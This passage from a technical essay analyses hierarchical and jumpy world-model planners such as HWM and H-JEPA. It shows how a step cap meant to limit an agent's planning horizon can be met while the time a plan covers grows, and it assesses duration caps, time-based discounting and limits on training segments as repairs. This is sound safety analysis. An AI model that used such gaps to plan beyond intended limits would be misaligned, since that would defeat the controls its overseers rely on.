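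*Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2023) builds on the same principle. Predictions at a whole range of discount rates form the *Laplace transform* of the time until an event, which determines the full distribution of that time. Converting the transform back into explicit times is difficult in practice because small errors in the predictions can become large errors in the estimated times. Earlier models that made this conversion produced blurred estimates.

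Even a perfect conversion would describe when the policy tends to reach a place, not how long a particular jump lasted. If the robot always passes a fire door at step 40 and never returns, a sample that shows it at the door must lie 40 steps ahead. But if it reaches the loading bay at step 200 and stays there, the bay looks the same at step 200 as at step 600. A sample from the bay could then lie any number of steps ahead from 200 upward. The expected distance is 299 steps, and in about one case in twenty it is more than 497. An observer can calculate these odds from the discount factor and the arrival time, but can't tell from the sampled state how long this jump was.

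## Hierarchical planners that set subgoals at coarse time scales

The planners in the previous section use a policy trained beforehand for each jump, such as one for walking to the stairs. A hierarchical planner can work without such policies by using a coarse model to choose a *subgoal*, a predicted state some way ahead, and a fine model to find the primitive actions that lead there. For the office robot, the coarse plan might be the stairs, then the lobby, then the loading bay, and the fine planner would first search only for a way to the stairs.

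HWM and H-JEPA, two systems from 2026, both set subgoals at coarse time scales. They learn from recordings without rewards and share several developers. The main difference is that HWM's two models share a latent space, while H-JEPA has a separate one for each level.

### HWM: a fine and a coarse model in one latent space

In HWM, the system described in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a single encoder turns images into latent states, and both models make their predictions in that space. The fine model is an ordinary world model that takes primitive actions. The coarse model takes *macro-actions*, each of which stands for a whole sequence of primitive actions, and learns as follows:

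1. The training program takes a stretch of a recording and picks a few moments in it as waypoints.
2. An *action encoder* compresses all the primitive actions between one waypoint and the next into a short vector, the macro-action. For a robot arm, this vector has four numbers.
3. The coarse model takes the latent state at the first waypoint and the macro-action, and predicts the latent state at the next waypoint.
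4. Training adjusts the action encoder and the coarse model together to reduce the error of this prediction.

The waypoints can be unevenly spaced. For the robot arm, the developers used stretches of up to four seconds and placed the middle waypoint at random, so a jump could last a fraction of a second or nearly the full four. For Push-T, the block-pushing task, they picked five waypoints from stretches of 25 to 70 primitive steps. Only the maze tests used jumps of equal length, ten steps each.

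The coarse model has no separate input for the length of a jump, so any information about it has to come through the macro-action. None of the macro-action's four numbers is reserved for length. When the planner later searches for macro-actions, it also implicitly sets how long the jumps last.

Planning takes two searches. The coarse planner looks for a sequence of $H$ macro-actions $l_{1:H}$ whose last predicted state is as close as possible to the goal $z_g$:

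$$l^{*}_{1:H} = \arg\min_{l_{1:H}} \big\| z_g - F^{(2)}(l_{1:H};\, z_1) \big\|_1.$$

Here $z_1$ is the current latent state and $F^{(2)}$ is the coarse model, applied $H$ times. The planner keeps only the first predicted state of the winning rollout, $\tilde z_1$, and uses it as the subgoal. The fine planner then looks for $h$ actions that bring the fine model $F^{(1)}$ as close as possible to that state:

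$$a^{*}_{1:h} = \arg\min_{a_{1:h}} \big\| \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a_{1:h};\, z_1) \big\|_1.$$

Because both models use the same latent space, the second search can compare its predictions with the subgoal directly.

Motor commands have known limits that a search can stay within, but a macro-action is a vector that a network learned to produce during training, and most possible vectors may not correspond to any real behaviour. HWM therefore stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training, starts its search from their average and spread, and restricts each number in the vector to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

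The size of the macro-action also matters. The coarse planner couldn't find a valid route when the macro-action had too few numbers. When it had too many, the coarse planner found routes whose subgoals the fine planner couldn't reach, because reaching them required first moving away from them. Four numbers worked best for the arm. In the mazes, replacing learned macro-actions with plain lists of the primitive actions cut success on the longest routes from 83% to 37%.

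### HWM on a robot arm, Push-T and mazes

In the hardest test, a real Franka robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, given only a picture of the finished scene. The arm must first move away from where it will end up, just as the office robot must walk away from the loading bay to reach the stairs.

V-JEPA 2's planner, which doesn't set its own subgoals, failed all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. HWM, whose fine model has the same design and training data, succeeded in 70% of the cup trials and 60% of the box trials. On drawer tasks, success rose from 30% to 70%. HWM's coarse plans for the arm were only two jumps long.

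The developers also gave V-JEPA 2's planner a hand-made picture of the moment of grasping as an intermediate goal. Its success rate rose from zero to 80% with both objects, matching HWM's rate when given the same picture. The fine model could therefore already predict well enough for the task, but the planner had lacked a subgoal. This fits Alrasheed and colleagues' finding that closer subgoals helped a planner much more than better predictions did.

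The table compares HWM with *flat* planners, which use a single model at a fine time scale. Push-T distances are in primitive steps, and maze distances are in grid cells along the shortest route. The maze layouts in the test were new to the models.

| Task | Distance to goal | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T | 50 | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 | 17% | 61% |
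| Maze | 5–8 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 | 44% | 83% |

HWM's extra parameters don't explain its advantage over the flat planners. A flat Push-T model with slightly more parameters than HWM succeeded in only 35% of trials at 50 steps and 15% at 75. The size of the gain in the longest mazes is less certain. In a separate comparison of model sizes, a flat planner of the standard size reached 63% in those mazes instead of 44%, which would reduce HWM's advantage from 39 percentage points to 20.

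HWM also needed less computation. It could beat the flat planner with a third of the planning time on Push-T at 50 steps, and with about a quarter of the time in the mazes.

On the longest maze routes, the flat planner planned up to 250 primitive steps ahead, with one prediction per step. HWM's coarse planner started with 47 predictions of ten steps each, so it planned 470 steps ahead. Even including the fine planner's ten predictions, HWM's rollouts contained less than a quarter as many predictions as the flat planner's and covered nearly twice as much time.

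### H-JEPA: a latent space for each level

When a fine model and a coarse planner share a latent space, it has to include every detail that affects the next moment, such as the angles of a walking robot's legs. The fine model needs these details, but they can interfere with coarse planning. If the goal is to reach a place in a maze, the robot's leg angles on arrival don't matter, but they still affect the distance between detailed latent states.

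Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each level of H-JEPA its own encoder and latent space. The first level encodes images, the second encodes the first level's latent states, and so on up. All levels train together. Each is trained to predict its own next latent state, so a higher level tends to drop details that change too fast to predict over its longer interval. (A later section covers what information remains.)

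Each level $\ell$ above the first has a stride $s_\ell$, counted in steps of the level below, and a *window* $w_\ell$, the number of lower-level states that each of its states summarizes. The window was one in all experiments. In the simulated tasks, the stride was two and one step at the lowest level covered five primitive steps. Steps at the higher levels therefore covered 10, 20 and 40 primitive steps.

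A subgoal from level 2 is a vector in level 2's latent space, so the planner can't compare it directly with a prediction from level 1. H-JEPA passes the level-1 prediction through level 2's encoder and measures the distance there. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) links its two levels in the same way. The lower planner can therefore choose any details that the subgoal leaves out. For example, a walking robot's legs can be in any position as long as its body gets to the right place.

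The lower rollout has to be long enough to reach the subgoals that the planner compares it with. If the lower planner matches the first $K_{\ell+1}$ subgoals from the level above, it needs a horizon of

$$H_\ell = K_{\ell+1}\,s_{\ell+1} + w_{\ell+1} - 1$$

steps. The last of these subgoals lies $K_{\ell+1}s_{\ell+1}$ lower-level steps ahead. Its window starts there and takes in $w_{\ell+1}$ states, so the rollout has to continue for another $w_{\ell+1}-1$ steps. With three subgoals, a stride of four and a window of three, for example, the lower planner would need $12 + 2 = 14$ predictions.

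When the agent replans as it goes, it matches only the first subgoal. With a stride of two and a window of one, the lower rollout is then two predictions long. The equation doesn't limit the top level's horizon, so a developer could raise it from 5 steps to 50, and every level below would still need only two predictions to reach its next subgoal.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with one to four levels in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. An expert needed an average of 82 primitive steps to reach the goals. All the planners had the same compute limit, and each success rate is an average over three training runs with 50 tasks. The time span is the number of top-level predictions multiplied by the number of primitive steps each one covers.

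| Levels | Predictions in the first top-level plan | Primitive steps per prediction | Time span | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5 | 115 | 18% |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 39% |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 40 | 120 | 63% |

All four planners looked about equally far ahead in time, but the deepest did so with three top-level predictions instead of 23. The drop from three levels to four could be due to chance, since the four-level result has a standard error of almost eight percentage points.

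Both the subgoals and the separate latent spaces seem to contribute. To test the latent spaces alone, Zhang and colleagues used a flat planner that rolled out the lowest level but measured distance to the goal in a higher level's space. With the three-level model, this planner succeeded in at most 22% of trials. To test subgoals alone, they built a version of HWM with the same code and data. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as this version. In a simpler navigation task with four rooms, and on Push-T, the two did about equally well.

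Subgoals also make it easier to judge whether the agent is making progress. When an expert carries out a task, the distance to the final goal in latent space often stalls or rises, while the distance to the next subgoal falls steadily. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation that is 1 if the distance falls at every step. The correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.75 for the final goal and from 0.89 to 1.00 for the next subgoal.

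Push-T is the exception to the finding that more levels help. Two levels did at least as well as one at every computing budget, but three levels did poorly even with the largest. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is too little training data. Each training clip must contain four states at the top level, which takes at least 61 primitive steps with three levels and 121 with four. Push-T recordings average only about 125 steps, so the three-level model had 58% as many clips per round of training as the flat one, and the four-level model had 14%. In the other environments, three-level models had 75% to 88% as many.

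The version of HWM with three or more levels also got worse on Push-T, as expected under this explanation, but depth and the amount of data changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. If the explanation is right, the length of the recordings also limits how long this method's jumps can be. Hour-long jumps would require recordings that last several hours. Geometric horizon models avoid this limit by using their own predictions as training targets.

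### Subgoals from trained networks

A planner can also get its subgoals from a trained network instead of searching for them. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, Director. Every eight primitive steps, its *manager* policy chooses a goal in latent space. Its *worker* policy chooses the primitive action at each step to reach that goal. Both policies learn from imagined rollouts. The manager's reward is the task reward plus a bonus for unfamiliar states, while the worker's reward depends only on how close it gets to the manager's goal.

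*Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that Director's world model predicts only one fine-grained step at a time. Director's hierarchy is in its policies, neither of which searches when the agent acts.

Hafner and colleagues tested Director with a four-legged robot in mazes of four sizes. The robot saw only through its own camera and earned a reward only at the goal. Dreamer, a similar agent without a manager, learned to solve the smallest maze, and Director learned to solve all four. The manager could choose goals much more than eight steps away, and it often learned to pick the most distant ones the worker could reach. The eight steps between its decisions are therefore a poor measure of how far ahead it aims.

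*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the coarse search with a network that predicts subgoals without taking actions as input. The network learns from successful recordings of Push-T to predict the latent state 25 primitive steps later. LeWorldModel then searches for actions that lead to the predicted state, and after 25 steps the network predicts another. The planner needs no image of the goal because the block ends up in the same target position in every successful recording. For the same reason, the network can't predict subgoals for a different final position without retraining.

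The table shows success over 256 trials for the better of two versions.

| Start | LeWorldModel alone | With FF-JEPA's subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps before the end of a recording | 95% | 96% |
| 75 steps before the end | 4% | 92% |
| Random position | 0% | 82% |

These results aren't directly comparable with HWM's, because each test here started near the end of a successful recording or from a random position. But they show that a planner may need to predict only a little at the coarse level. FF-JEPA makes one coarse prediction at a time, covering 25 steps, and still guides the block to its target over as many as 300 steps. Its long-range guidance comes from the recordings, much as the simulated vehicle's came from its terminal value function.

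*SAGE* (2026) extends this approach by using the subgoal to suggest actions as well as to score them. One network can propose subgoals for several durations, and the planner specifies which duration to use, so an observer could read the intended length of a jump directly.

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) uses a trained network to choose subgoals in HWM. The network takes the current state, the goal and the number of coarse steps left, and outputs a vector that the coarse model accepts in place of an encoded macro-action. The model's first prediction becomes the subgoal. The network replaces a search that could adjust candidate plans up to 72,000 times per decision. The success rate rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four tasks and stayed the same on the fourth.

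The program still predicts the rest of the coarse plan, but those predictions don't affect the subgoal. A developer could delete every prediction after the first, keep the number of remaining steps as an input, and get exactly the same behaviour. The agent would then predict only one coarse step while heading for a goal many steps away.

### When the search exploits the coarse model

Adding a coarse level doesn't always help. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added HWM's scheme to LeWorldModel without changing the original model. On Push-T, the hierarchical planner did worse than the flat one at every distance. At 50 steps, for example, success fell from 52.7% to 38.7%.

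To find the cause, they gave the fine planner real future states from recordings as subgoals. Success at 50 steps then rose to 73.3%, so the fine planner could follow good subgoals and the coarse search was supplying bad ones. The search scores a plan only by its predicted end state, although the planner then uses just the first part of the plan. In plans of two jumps, the predicted end state was almost perfect, with an error of 0.011, but the predicted state after the first jump had an error of 0.347, compared with 0.081 for macro-actions taken from recordings.

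Caselli and colleagues got better subgoals by keeping the search close to macro-actions from the training recordings. This raised success to 48.7% at 50 steps, still below the flat planner, and to 32.7% at 75 steps, compared with 18% for the flat planner.

HWM's percentile limits are a milder version of the same precaution, and they don't fully solve the problem. Zhang, Chandra and da Silva (2026), in *What Should World Models Plan Over?*, compared the fine model's predictions with what happened. The error for actions that HWM's planner had chosen was about seven times the error for recorded actions on Push-T, and almost 14 times on a task with a cube.

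Their own planner, MotionPort, searches over codes that describe how the agent's body moves. On AntMaze tasks with distant goals and a stricter criterion for reaching them, it succeeded in 72% of 25 trials, while HWM and H-JEPA never succeeded. So H-JEPA's good results in AntMaze don't extend to much longer routes, although nothing in its design prevents the top level from planning them.

### Replanning and the shrinking horizon

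In HWM and H-JEPA, the agent pursues only the first subgoal of each coarse plan. After it carries out some or all of the fine plan, it takes a new image and replans at both levels. The later subgoals help the coarse planner choose a good first one, but the agent discards them.

If the coarse horizon stayed the same, every new plan could put the arrival just as far in the future as the last one, and the agent might never get there. HWM avoids this by shortening the horizon as time passes:

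$$H_t = \max\big(H_{\min},\; H - \lfloor t/h \rfloor\big).$$

Here $t$ is the elapsed time in fine-model steps, $h$ is the fine planner's horizon, and $H_{\min}$ is the shortest coarse horizon allowed. For Push-T goals 75 primitive steps away, $H$ and $h$ are both five, $H_{\min}$ is one, and a fine-model step covers five primitive steps. The coarse horizon therefore starts at five jumps and shrinks by one every 25 primitive steps. The agent replans each time the horizon shrinks, so its successive plans contain five, four, three, two and then one jump.

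This schedule is based on jumps of 25 primitive steps each. But in the recordings used to train the coarse model on Push-T, jumps averaged at most 17.5 steps, since each stretch of up to 70 steps contained four jumps. The schedule is a rule of thumb for when to stop planning so far ahead, and it doesn't show how long the planned jumps last.

H-JEPA replans every ten primitive steps, and the planning horizon of its top level shrinks to one during a trial. Once a level's horizon reaches one, the planner drops that level, and the level below plans directly toward the final goal.

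Some planners commit to their subgoals for longer. The planner in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) works through its whole sequence of subgoals before it makes a new coarse plan. Caselli and colleagues tried planning the sequence once at the start and switching to the next subgoal after a fixed time. At 50 steps, this raised success from 48.7% to 64.0%, above the flat planner. At 75 steps, it lowered success from 32.7% to 22.0%, perhaps because the later subgoals were less accurate and the agent had no chance to correct them.

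In November 2026, Zhang, Chandra and da Silva reported that changing the schedule alone can raise success rates. They gave HWM and H-JEPA Push-T goals only 25 steps away and allowed 50 steps to reach them. With the usual schedule, the upper level kept issuing subgoals until step 40, well after the agent could have arrived. HWM succeeded in 40% of 50 tasks and H-JEPA in 38%. When the researchers set the upper horizon to three and left the models unchanged, both systems switched to the final goal at step 30 and succeeded in 70% of tasks.

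A likely reason is that the coarse planner scores a plan only by where it ends. If the office robot plans a ten-minute trip to a loading bay five minutes away, a route that detours to the kitchen first can score just as well as a direct one, so the robot could take the detour. But the shorter horizon also changed how often the planner corrected its subgoals before the switch, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding detours.

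## Whether a cap on imagined steps limits the time a plan covers

HWM and H-JEPA plan about as far ahead as flat planners, or further, with far fewer predictions. A rule that limits only the number of predictions could therefore leave the time their plans cover unchanged, depending on how much time each prediction covers.

### The argument for a step cap

As a limit on time, a step cap rests on two premises and a conclusion:

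1. The planner uses at most $N$ imagined steps in a rollout.
2. Each imagined step covers at most a known time $\Delta$.
3. So the plan covers at most $N\Delta$.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises hold for Holtman's short-horizon agent. Its cap on steps therefore also limits the time its plans cover, as Holtman's reasons for a limit require.

Jumps undermine the premise about time but not the one about the number of steps, since a planner that imagines ten jumps has imagined ten steps. With a fixed stride, there is still a maximum $\Delta$, but it is longer than a primitive step. With jumps of random length, or options that run until something happens, there may be no maximum.

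For a hierarchical planner, a cap must also specify which predictions count towards $N$. Even counting those at every level does little to limit the time a plan covers. Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA in a simulated world of four rooms, where the goal was two rooms away. Their flat planner's first rollout used 23 predictions to cover 115 primitive steps. The four-level planner began with three predictions at the top level and two at each of the three levels below, for a total of nine, and its plan covered 120 primitive steps. The three-level planner began with ten predictions and also covered 120. A cap of ten across all levels would therefore allow both hierarchical plans but limit the flat planner to 50 primitive steps.

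### Ten steps, three time spans

Suppose a rule allows ten imagined steps and the robot acts four times a second, so a primitive step lasts 0.25 seconds. The table compares a flat model, a model with a stride of 16, and a geometric horizon model with a discount factor of 0.99.

| What one imagined step covers | Time per imagined step | Time span of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One primitive step | 0.25 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
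| 16 primitive steps | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| A random number, 100 on average | 25 seconds on average | 250 seconds on average |

All three planners obey the rule equally well, but the longest average time span is 100 times the shortest.

The geometric model's time span also varies from one rollout to the next. If the jumps are independent, the total number of primitive steps in $N$ jumps has the following mean and standard deviation:

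$$\text{mean} = \frac{N}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{N\gamma}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Ten jumps at a discount factor of 0.99 cover an average of 1,000 steps (250 seconds), with a standard deviation of about 315 steps (79 seconds). Nine in ten rollouts cover between about 136 and 392 seconds, and about one in 200 covers more than 500 seconds. The minimum is 2.5 seconds, which requires all ten jumps to end after one step, and there is no upper limit.

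The settings Farebrother and colleagues used in their mazes show that the number of imagined steps can be a poor measure of the time a plan covers. With most base policies, their plans had five jumps and covered 500 primitive steps on average. With the hierarchical imitation policy, their plans had 24 jumps and covered 600 primitive steps on average, or 25 per jump. A cap of ten jumps would allow the five-jump plans and forbid the 24-jump plans, although the latter cover only a fifth more time.

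### Uncounted time and undetermined time

There are two reasons a step count may not show how much time a plan covers. Sometimes the length of each jump is recorded, but nobody has multiplied it by the number of steps. In other cases, the model's jumps have no definite length, so the time span can't be calculated this way.

A cap on imagined steps does not account for the time span of H-JEPA's plans in the simulated tasks, but anyone who has the settings can calculate it. Three predictions at the fourth level cover 120 primitive steps. A rule could require developers to disclose the stride at every level and the length of a primitive step.

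But even a recorded number can be wrong. Many robot models learn from DROID, a collection of recordings of people operating robot arms remotely. According to Zhang and colleagues, the robots recorded 15 frames a second, but the video files are labeled 60. A program that uses this label to sample four frames a second keeps every fifteenth frame, which is really one frame a second. Zhang and colleagues found that this error affected the robot model from *V-JEPA 2*. Its documentation gives four frames a second, so a predicted step should cover 0.25 seconds, but it covers about one second of recorded movement. If the planners in the table had the same fault, their ten steps would cover 10, 160 and 1,000 seconds.

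The time that HWM's plans cover on the robot arm is undetermined, because the jumps vary in length and the coarse model has no separate input for time. Counting the primitive actions inside a jump wouldn't show how long it lasts either. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* defines an action as the change in the arm's position between two frames, and the frame rate varied during training, from three to ten frames per second for DROID and from one to five for another collection. Ten actions could therefore cover one second of movement or ten. The same applies to the fine model, so a step may not cover a known amount of time even without jumps.

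Geometric horizon models fall between these two cases. An inspector can calculate the average time span and its spread from the discount factors, but not how much time a particular plan covers.

More disclosure can fix uncounted time. If the duration is undetermined, a developer has to measure it or build a different model.

### Does the longer time span matter?

A coarse plan can leave out detail and still be carried out, so its vagueness doesn't make its length harmless. HWM's failures on the real arm came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses, and its developers suspect that the coarse subgoals had lost details that precise control needs. But when they made the macro-action smaller, the decoded predictions often still showed when the gripper touched something or which way it was moving, even though they were blurrier. That was enough for the coarse planner, and the fine planner worked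 out the rest as the arm moved.

Missing detail makes long plans fail more often, but it doesn't shorten them or stop the robot from starting on them. Holtman's concern about long-term projects applies as soon as the agent starts to invest in one.

All the jumps in a plan should count toward the time it covers, even though HWM and H-JEPA pursue only the first subgoal of each plan. The coarse planner chooses the whole sequence by how close its last predicted state comes to the goal. The office robot heads for the stairs because the plan that starts there ends in the loading bay. If the planner could predict only as far as the first subgoal, it would have no basis for choosing the stairs over a spot directly above the bay.

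The objection would also apply to Holtman's original proposal. The short-horizon agent replans at every step, so it too discards most of each plan. Its horizon still matters because the consequences it can predict affect which action it takes now.

A third objection is that flat planners with a short horizon can also reach distant goals by replanning. V-JEPA 2's planner plans one step ahead, yet it moved the arm's gripper to within 4 centimetres of a target position, getting closer with every action. A step cap doesn't limit how long an agent pursues a goal, which is the purpose of Holtman's separate interlock.

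But replanning works only if every short plan leads in a useful direction. To pick up and place an object, V-JEPA 2's planner used three goal images in turn, the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final one for four. With only the final image, it failed even when it planned six steps ahead, whereas HWM usually succeeded with two coarse predictions and two fine ones. On seven drawer tasks, the flat planner succeeded only at the two that needed a straight push or pull.

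The flat planner therefore had more imagined steps but could do less, because it couldn't plan a movement that first takes the arm away from the goal. Accepting a temporary setback is useful for moving cups, but an agent also needs to do this to make the long-term investments that Holtman wanted to rule out. A cap on imagined steps that restricts this ability in flat planners but not in jumpy ones doesn't account for an important difference between them.

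Better scoring can also guide an agent towards distant goals, much as a terminal value function does, without changing the number of steps or the time they cover. In the four-room task, Zhang and colleagues used the lowest level of a three-level model as a flat planner. It succeeded in 43% of trials when distances were measured in its own latent space, and in 71% when they were measured in the top level's latent space, although its predictions were the same. The full hierarchy succeeded in 96%.

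### A cap on total duration

The obvious repair is to limit time directly. If jump $i$ lasts $d_i$, the rule becomes

$$d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n \le T_{\max},$$

and the number of jumps no longer matters. With a limit of 40 seconds, the robot could use 160 primitive steps or ten jumps of 16 steps each.

To apply this rule, an inspector needs the duration of every jump. For fixed strides, the inspector can calculate it from the settings and a reliable frame rate. For geometric jumps, the inspector also has to decide whether the 40-second limit applies to the average duration or to a given share of jumps. A single jump at a discount factor of 0.99 averages 25 seconds, so it complies if the limit applies to the average, but it has a 20% chance of lasting longer than 40 seconds ($0.99^{160}$). If at most one jump in twenty may exceed the limit, the average has to come down to about 13 seconds.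 No discount factor above zero guarantees that a geometric jump stays within the limit. Chung and colleagues' universal horizon model avoids this problem because it takes the number of steps as an input, so the planner can add up exact durations.

The durations of HWM's jumps on the robot arm are unknown, so they can't be added up. One could assume a worst-case duration for each jump, or train the model to predict how long its jumps take, which a later section discusses.

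A limit in seconds also has to specify whether it counts the time the plan predicts or the time that passes while the robot plans and acts. V-JEPA 2's planner takes 16 seconds to choose an action, and the arm completes each action before it receives the next. The 18 actions for picking up and placing an object should take 4.5 seconds at the documented frame rate, but choosing them takes almost five minutes. With the Cosmos video model, the same task takes more than an hour. If the limit is meant to give people time to intervene, the slow planner is safer than its predicted time span suggests, but a faster computer would shrink that margin.

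The cap also has to apply to a whole chain of predictions. Otherwise, a developer could split a long plan into several short ones, each starting from the previous one's last predicted state. Like any limit on rollouts, the cap doesn't affect foresight that comes from a value function or a trained policy.

### Discounting by elapsed time

A softer alternative is to give later rewards less weight. The planner has to base the discount on elapsed time, not on the number of jumps. The trip to the loading bay takes 1,200 primitive steps, which the robot can cover in five jumps. With a discount factor of 0.999 per primitive step, a reward at the bay keeps 30% of its weight ($0.999^{1200}$). If the planner applied the same factor once per jump, the reward would keep 99.5% ($0.999^5$), and the developer could give distant rewards more weight by lengthening the jumps.

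Farebrother and colleagues prove that their planner's discount doesn't depend on how the jumps divide up the time. Suppose the robot follows a single policy and the overall discount factor is 0.999. Evaluated as one jump, the sampled state lies 1,000 steps ahead on average. Now split this into a jump with a discount factor of 0.99 and another with 0.999. The first sampled state lies 100 steps ahead on average and gets a weight of 0.1. The second lies 1,100 steps ahead and gets a weight of 0.9. The weighted average is the same as before:

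$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1{,}100 = 1{,}000.$$

The proof covers the full distribution of states, not just the average, and it also covers plans that switch between policies.

This discount also limits the average length of each jump. An overall discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance of stopping at each step, even in the middle of a jump, so no jump can average more than 100 steps. Extra jumps also add little weight. If all but the last of ten jumps average 50 steps, jumps six to ten together get only $1/32$ of the total weight.

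The discount can be applied without knowing how long a particular jump lasted. With geometric jumps, the discount factors are enough. With a fixed stride of $s$, the planner multiplies by $\gamma^s$ per jump, and the standard model of an option already includes the discount. HWM's jumps on the arm are again a problem because their durations are unknown. HWM, H-JEPA and V-JEPA 2's planner also have nothing to discount, since they score a plan by its distance from a goal instead of adding up rewards.

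Even where a discount applies, it affects only how the agent trades early rewards against later ones. If the loading bay is the only place with a reward, any plan that reaches it has a higher value than the plans that don't, which are worth zero. This is true even if the reward comes after 1,200 steps, when a discount factor of 0.97 would leave it with less than a trillionth of its weight.

A planner that drew 256 states from a single jump would almost never see one so far ahead, but a planner that chains jumps samples the last state in every rollout and then multiplies its reward by a small weight. With enough jumps, it could find the bay and rank the plans correctly despite such a small value. A discount therefore works best as a limit when the agent has something worthwhile to do in the near future.

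### A limit on the length of training segments

A developer could also limit each stretch of recording in the training data to, say, four seconds, so that the model is never trained on a longer jump. HWM's developers used this maximum for the robot arm, though not as a safety measure.

This kind of limit can restore the premise about time per step. With a cap of ten jumps and at most four seconds per jump, a plan covers at most 40 seconds. The limit could work even for HWM's arm, because the inspector doesn't need to know how long any particular jump lasts. But the inspector must know how the developer cut up the recordings and their true frame rate. With the wrong frame rate label on the DROID files, a stretch meant to last four seconds would really last 16.

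The step cap is still essential, because limiting the length of training segments doesn't stop a planner from chaining jumps. Even two jumps can cover more time than a training segment. In HWM's training, either of the two jumps in a segment could last nearly four seconds, but not both. In planning, nothing prevents two such jumps in a row, which would cover almost eight seconds.

In the maze tests from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the coarse model trained on 60-step segments, each divided into six jumps, taken from recordings 100 steps long. Plans for the most distant goals covered 470 steps, nearly five times the length of any recording, and the planner still usually succeeded.

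The limit on a single jump may not always hold either. HWM's percentile limits apply to each number in a macro-action separately, so the search can still find a combination that never occurred in training, and nobody knows how long a jump with that macro-action would last.

The length of training segments puts no useful limit on how far a geometric horizon model can jump. Such models learn from single transitions and their own predictions, so Farebrother and colleagues' model can learn jumps averaging 250 primitive steps from recordings cut into one-step pieces.

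## Whether a step cap favours longer jumps

If a planner can simulate only a few steps, longer jumps let it plan further ahead, so a step cap might lead to models with longer jumps. That depends on what sets the jump length and on how much less reliable predictions become as jumps get longer.

### Three routes to longer jumps

Training is one way a step cap can lengthen jumps, even if nobody intends it. A model learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters along a *gradient*, the direction that most improves its score. If some of those parameters control when a jump ends, and the score depends on what the agent achieves with a limited number of jumps, these adjustments can make the jumps longer. This can happen with options whose termination conditions are learned. It could also happen in a system like the Predictron, whose training doesn't fix how much time an internal step covers.

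A planner's search can also favour longer jumps without any change to the model. In HWM's models for the robot arm and Push-T, a macro-action implicitly determines how long the jump lasts. If the coarse planner has only two jumps and the goal is far away, macro-actions that get further will score better, and some of them get further because they last longer. Others may get further by moving faster, which would score equally well. HWM's percentile limits on macro-actions restrict both kinds.

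Finally, developers can try several jump lengths and keep the one with the best benchmark score. If they run the benchmark under a step cap, jumps too short to reach the goal within the cap will do badly. A cap can favour longer jumps in this way for every jumpy model with an adjustable jump length.

In H-JEPA and in HWM's maze model, a step cap can favour longer jumps only if the designers choose a longer stride before training. Zhang and colleagues fixed a stride of two for each higher level. According to *WARP-JEPA*, each macro-action combines exactly two actions from the level below, so the search can't lengthen a jump. Jumps vary in length in HWM's other models, but H-JEPA and HWM both learn without rewards, so no reward gradient sets the length of a jump.

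### An invented example

Suppose a goal is 80 primitive steps away and a developer can choose one of three jump lengths. A plan works only if every jump succeeds, and jumps succeed or fail independently. All the numbers are invented.

| Length of a jump | Success per jump | Jumps needed | Success of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 99% | 10 | 90% |
| 16 steps | 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 40 steps | 80% | 2 | 64% |

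A cap on the number of jumps rules out short jumps but doesn't favour the longest ones. Without a cap, the developer does best with ten jumps of 8 steps. With a cap of five jumps, 8-step jumps get only halfway, and 16-step jumps beat 40-step jumps by 77% to 64%.

In general, if the goal is $D$ steps away and a jump of $s$ steps succeeds with probability $p_s$, the developer wants to maximise

$$p_s^{\,D/s} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad s \ge \frac{D}{N},$$

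where $N$ is the cap. The cap sets a minimum length and has no other effect on the choice.

That minimum rises with the distance to the goal. If the goal is 160 steps away, only the 40-step jumps can reach it under a cap of five jumps. Plans using them succeed 41% of the time, compared with 82% for plans using twenty 8-step jumps. If the goal is 400 steps away, each of the five jumps would have to cover 80 steps. If the developer can't build a model that jumps that far, the cap limits how far ahead the agent can plan.

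A developer may also prefer long jumps when there is no cap. If 40-step jumps succeeded 96% of the time, two in a row would succeed 92% of the time, more often than the ten short ones. Long jumps in a capped system therefore don't show that the cap caused them.

The example assumes that a plan has to reach the goal. In an open corridor, an agent could use five 8-step jumps to get halfway, plan again, and still succeed 90% of the time. The cap would then not affect the best jump length. The cap matters more when the route first leads away from the goal, as the office robot's route to the stairs does.

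The result also depends on which steps the cap counts. Suppose a fine planner has to work out the first jump one primitive step at a time. A complete plan then takes $D/s$ coarse predictions and $s$ fine ones. For the goal 80 steps away, that makes 18 predictions with 8-step jumps, 21 with 16-step jumps and 42 with 40-step jumps. Of these three, a cap of 20 across both levels would allow only the 8-step jumps. To look further ahead under such a cap, a developer could add more levels with short strides, as in H-JEPA.

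### Options learned under a price per decision

The closest evidence for the training route comes from Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*. They worked with the *option-critic*, a method that learns both the policies of options and their termination conditions from reward. After each step, it compares $Q(s,o)$, the value of continuing option $o$ in state $s$, with $V(s)$, the value of choosing again. The difference is the option's *advantage*:

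$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s).$$

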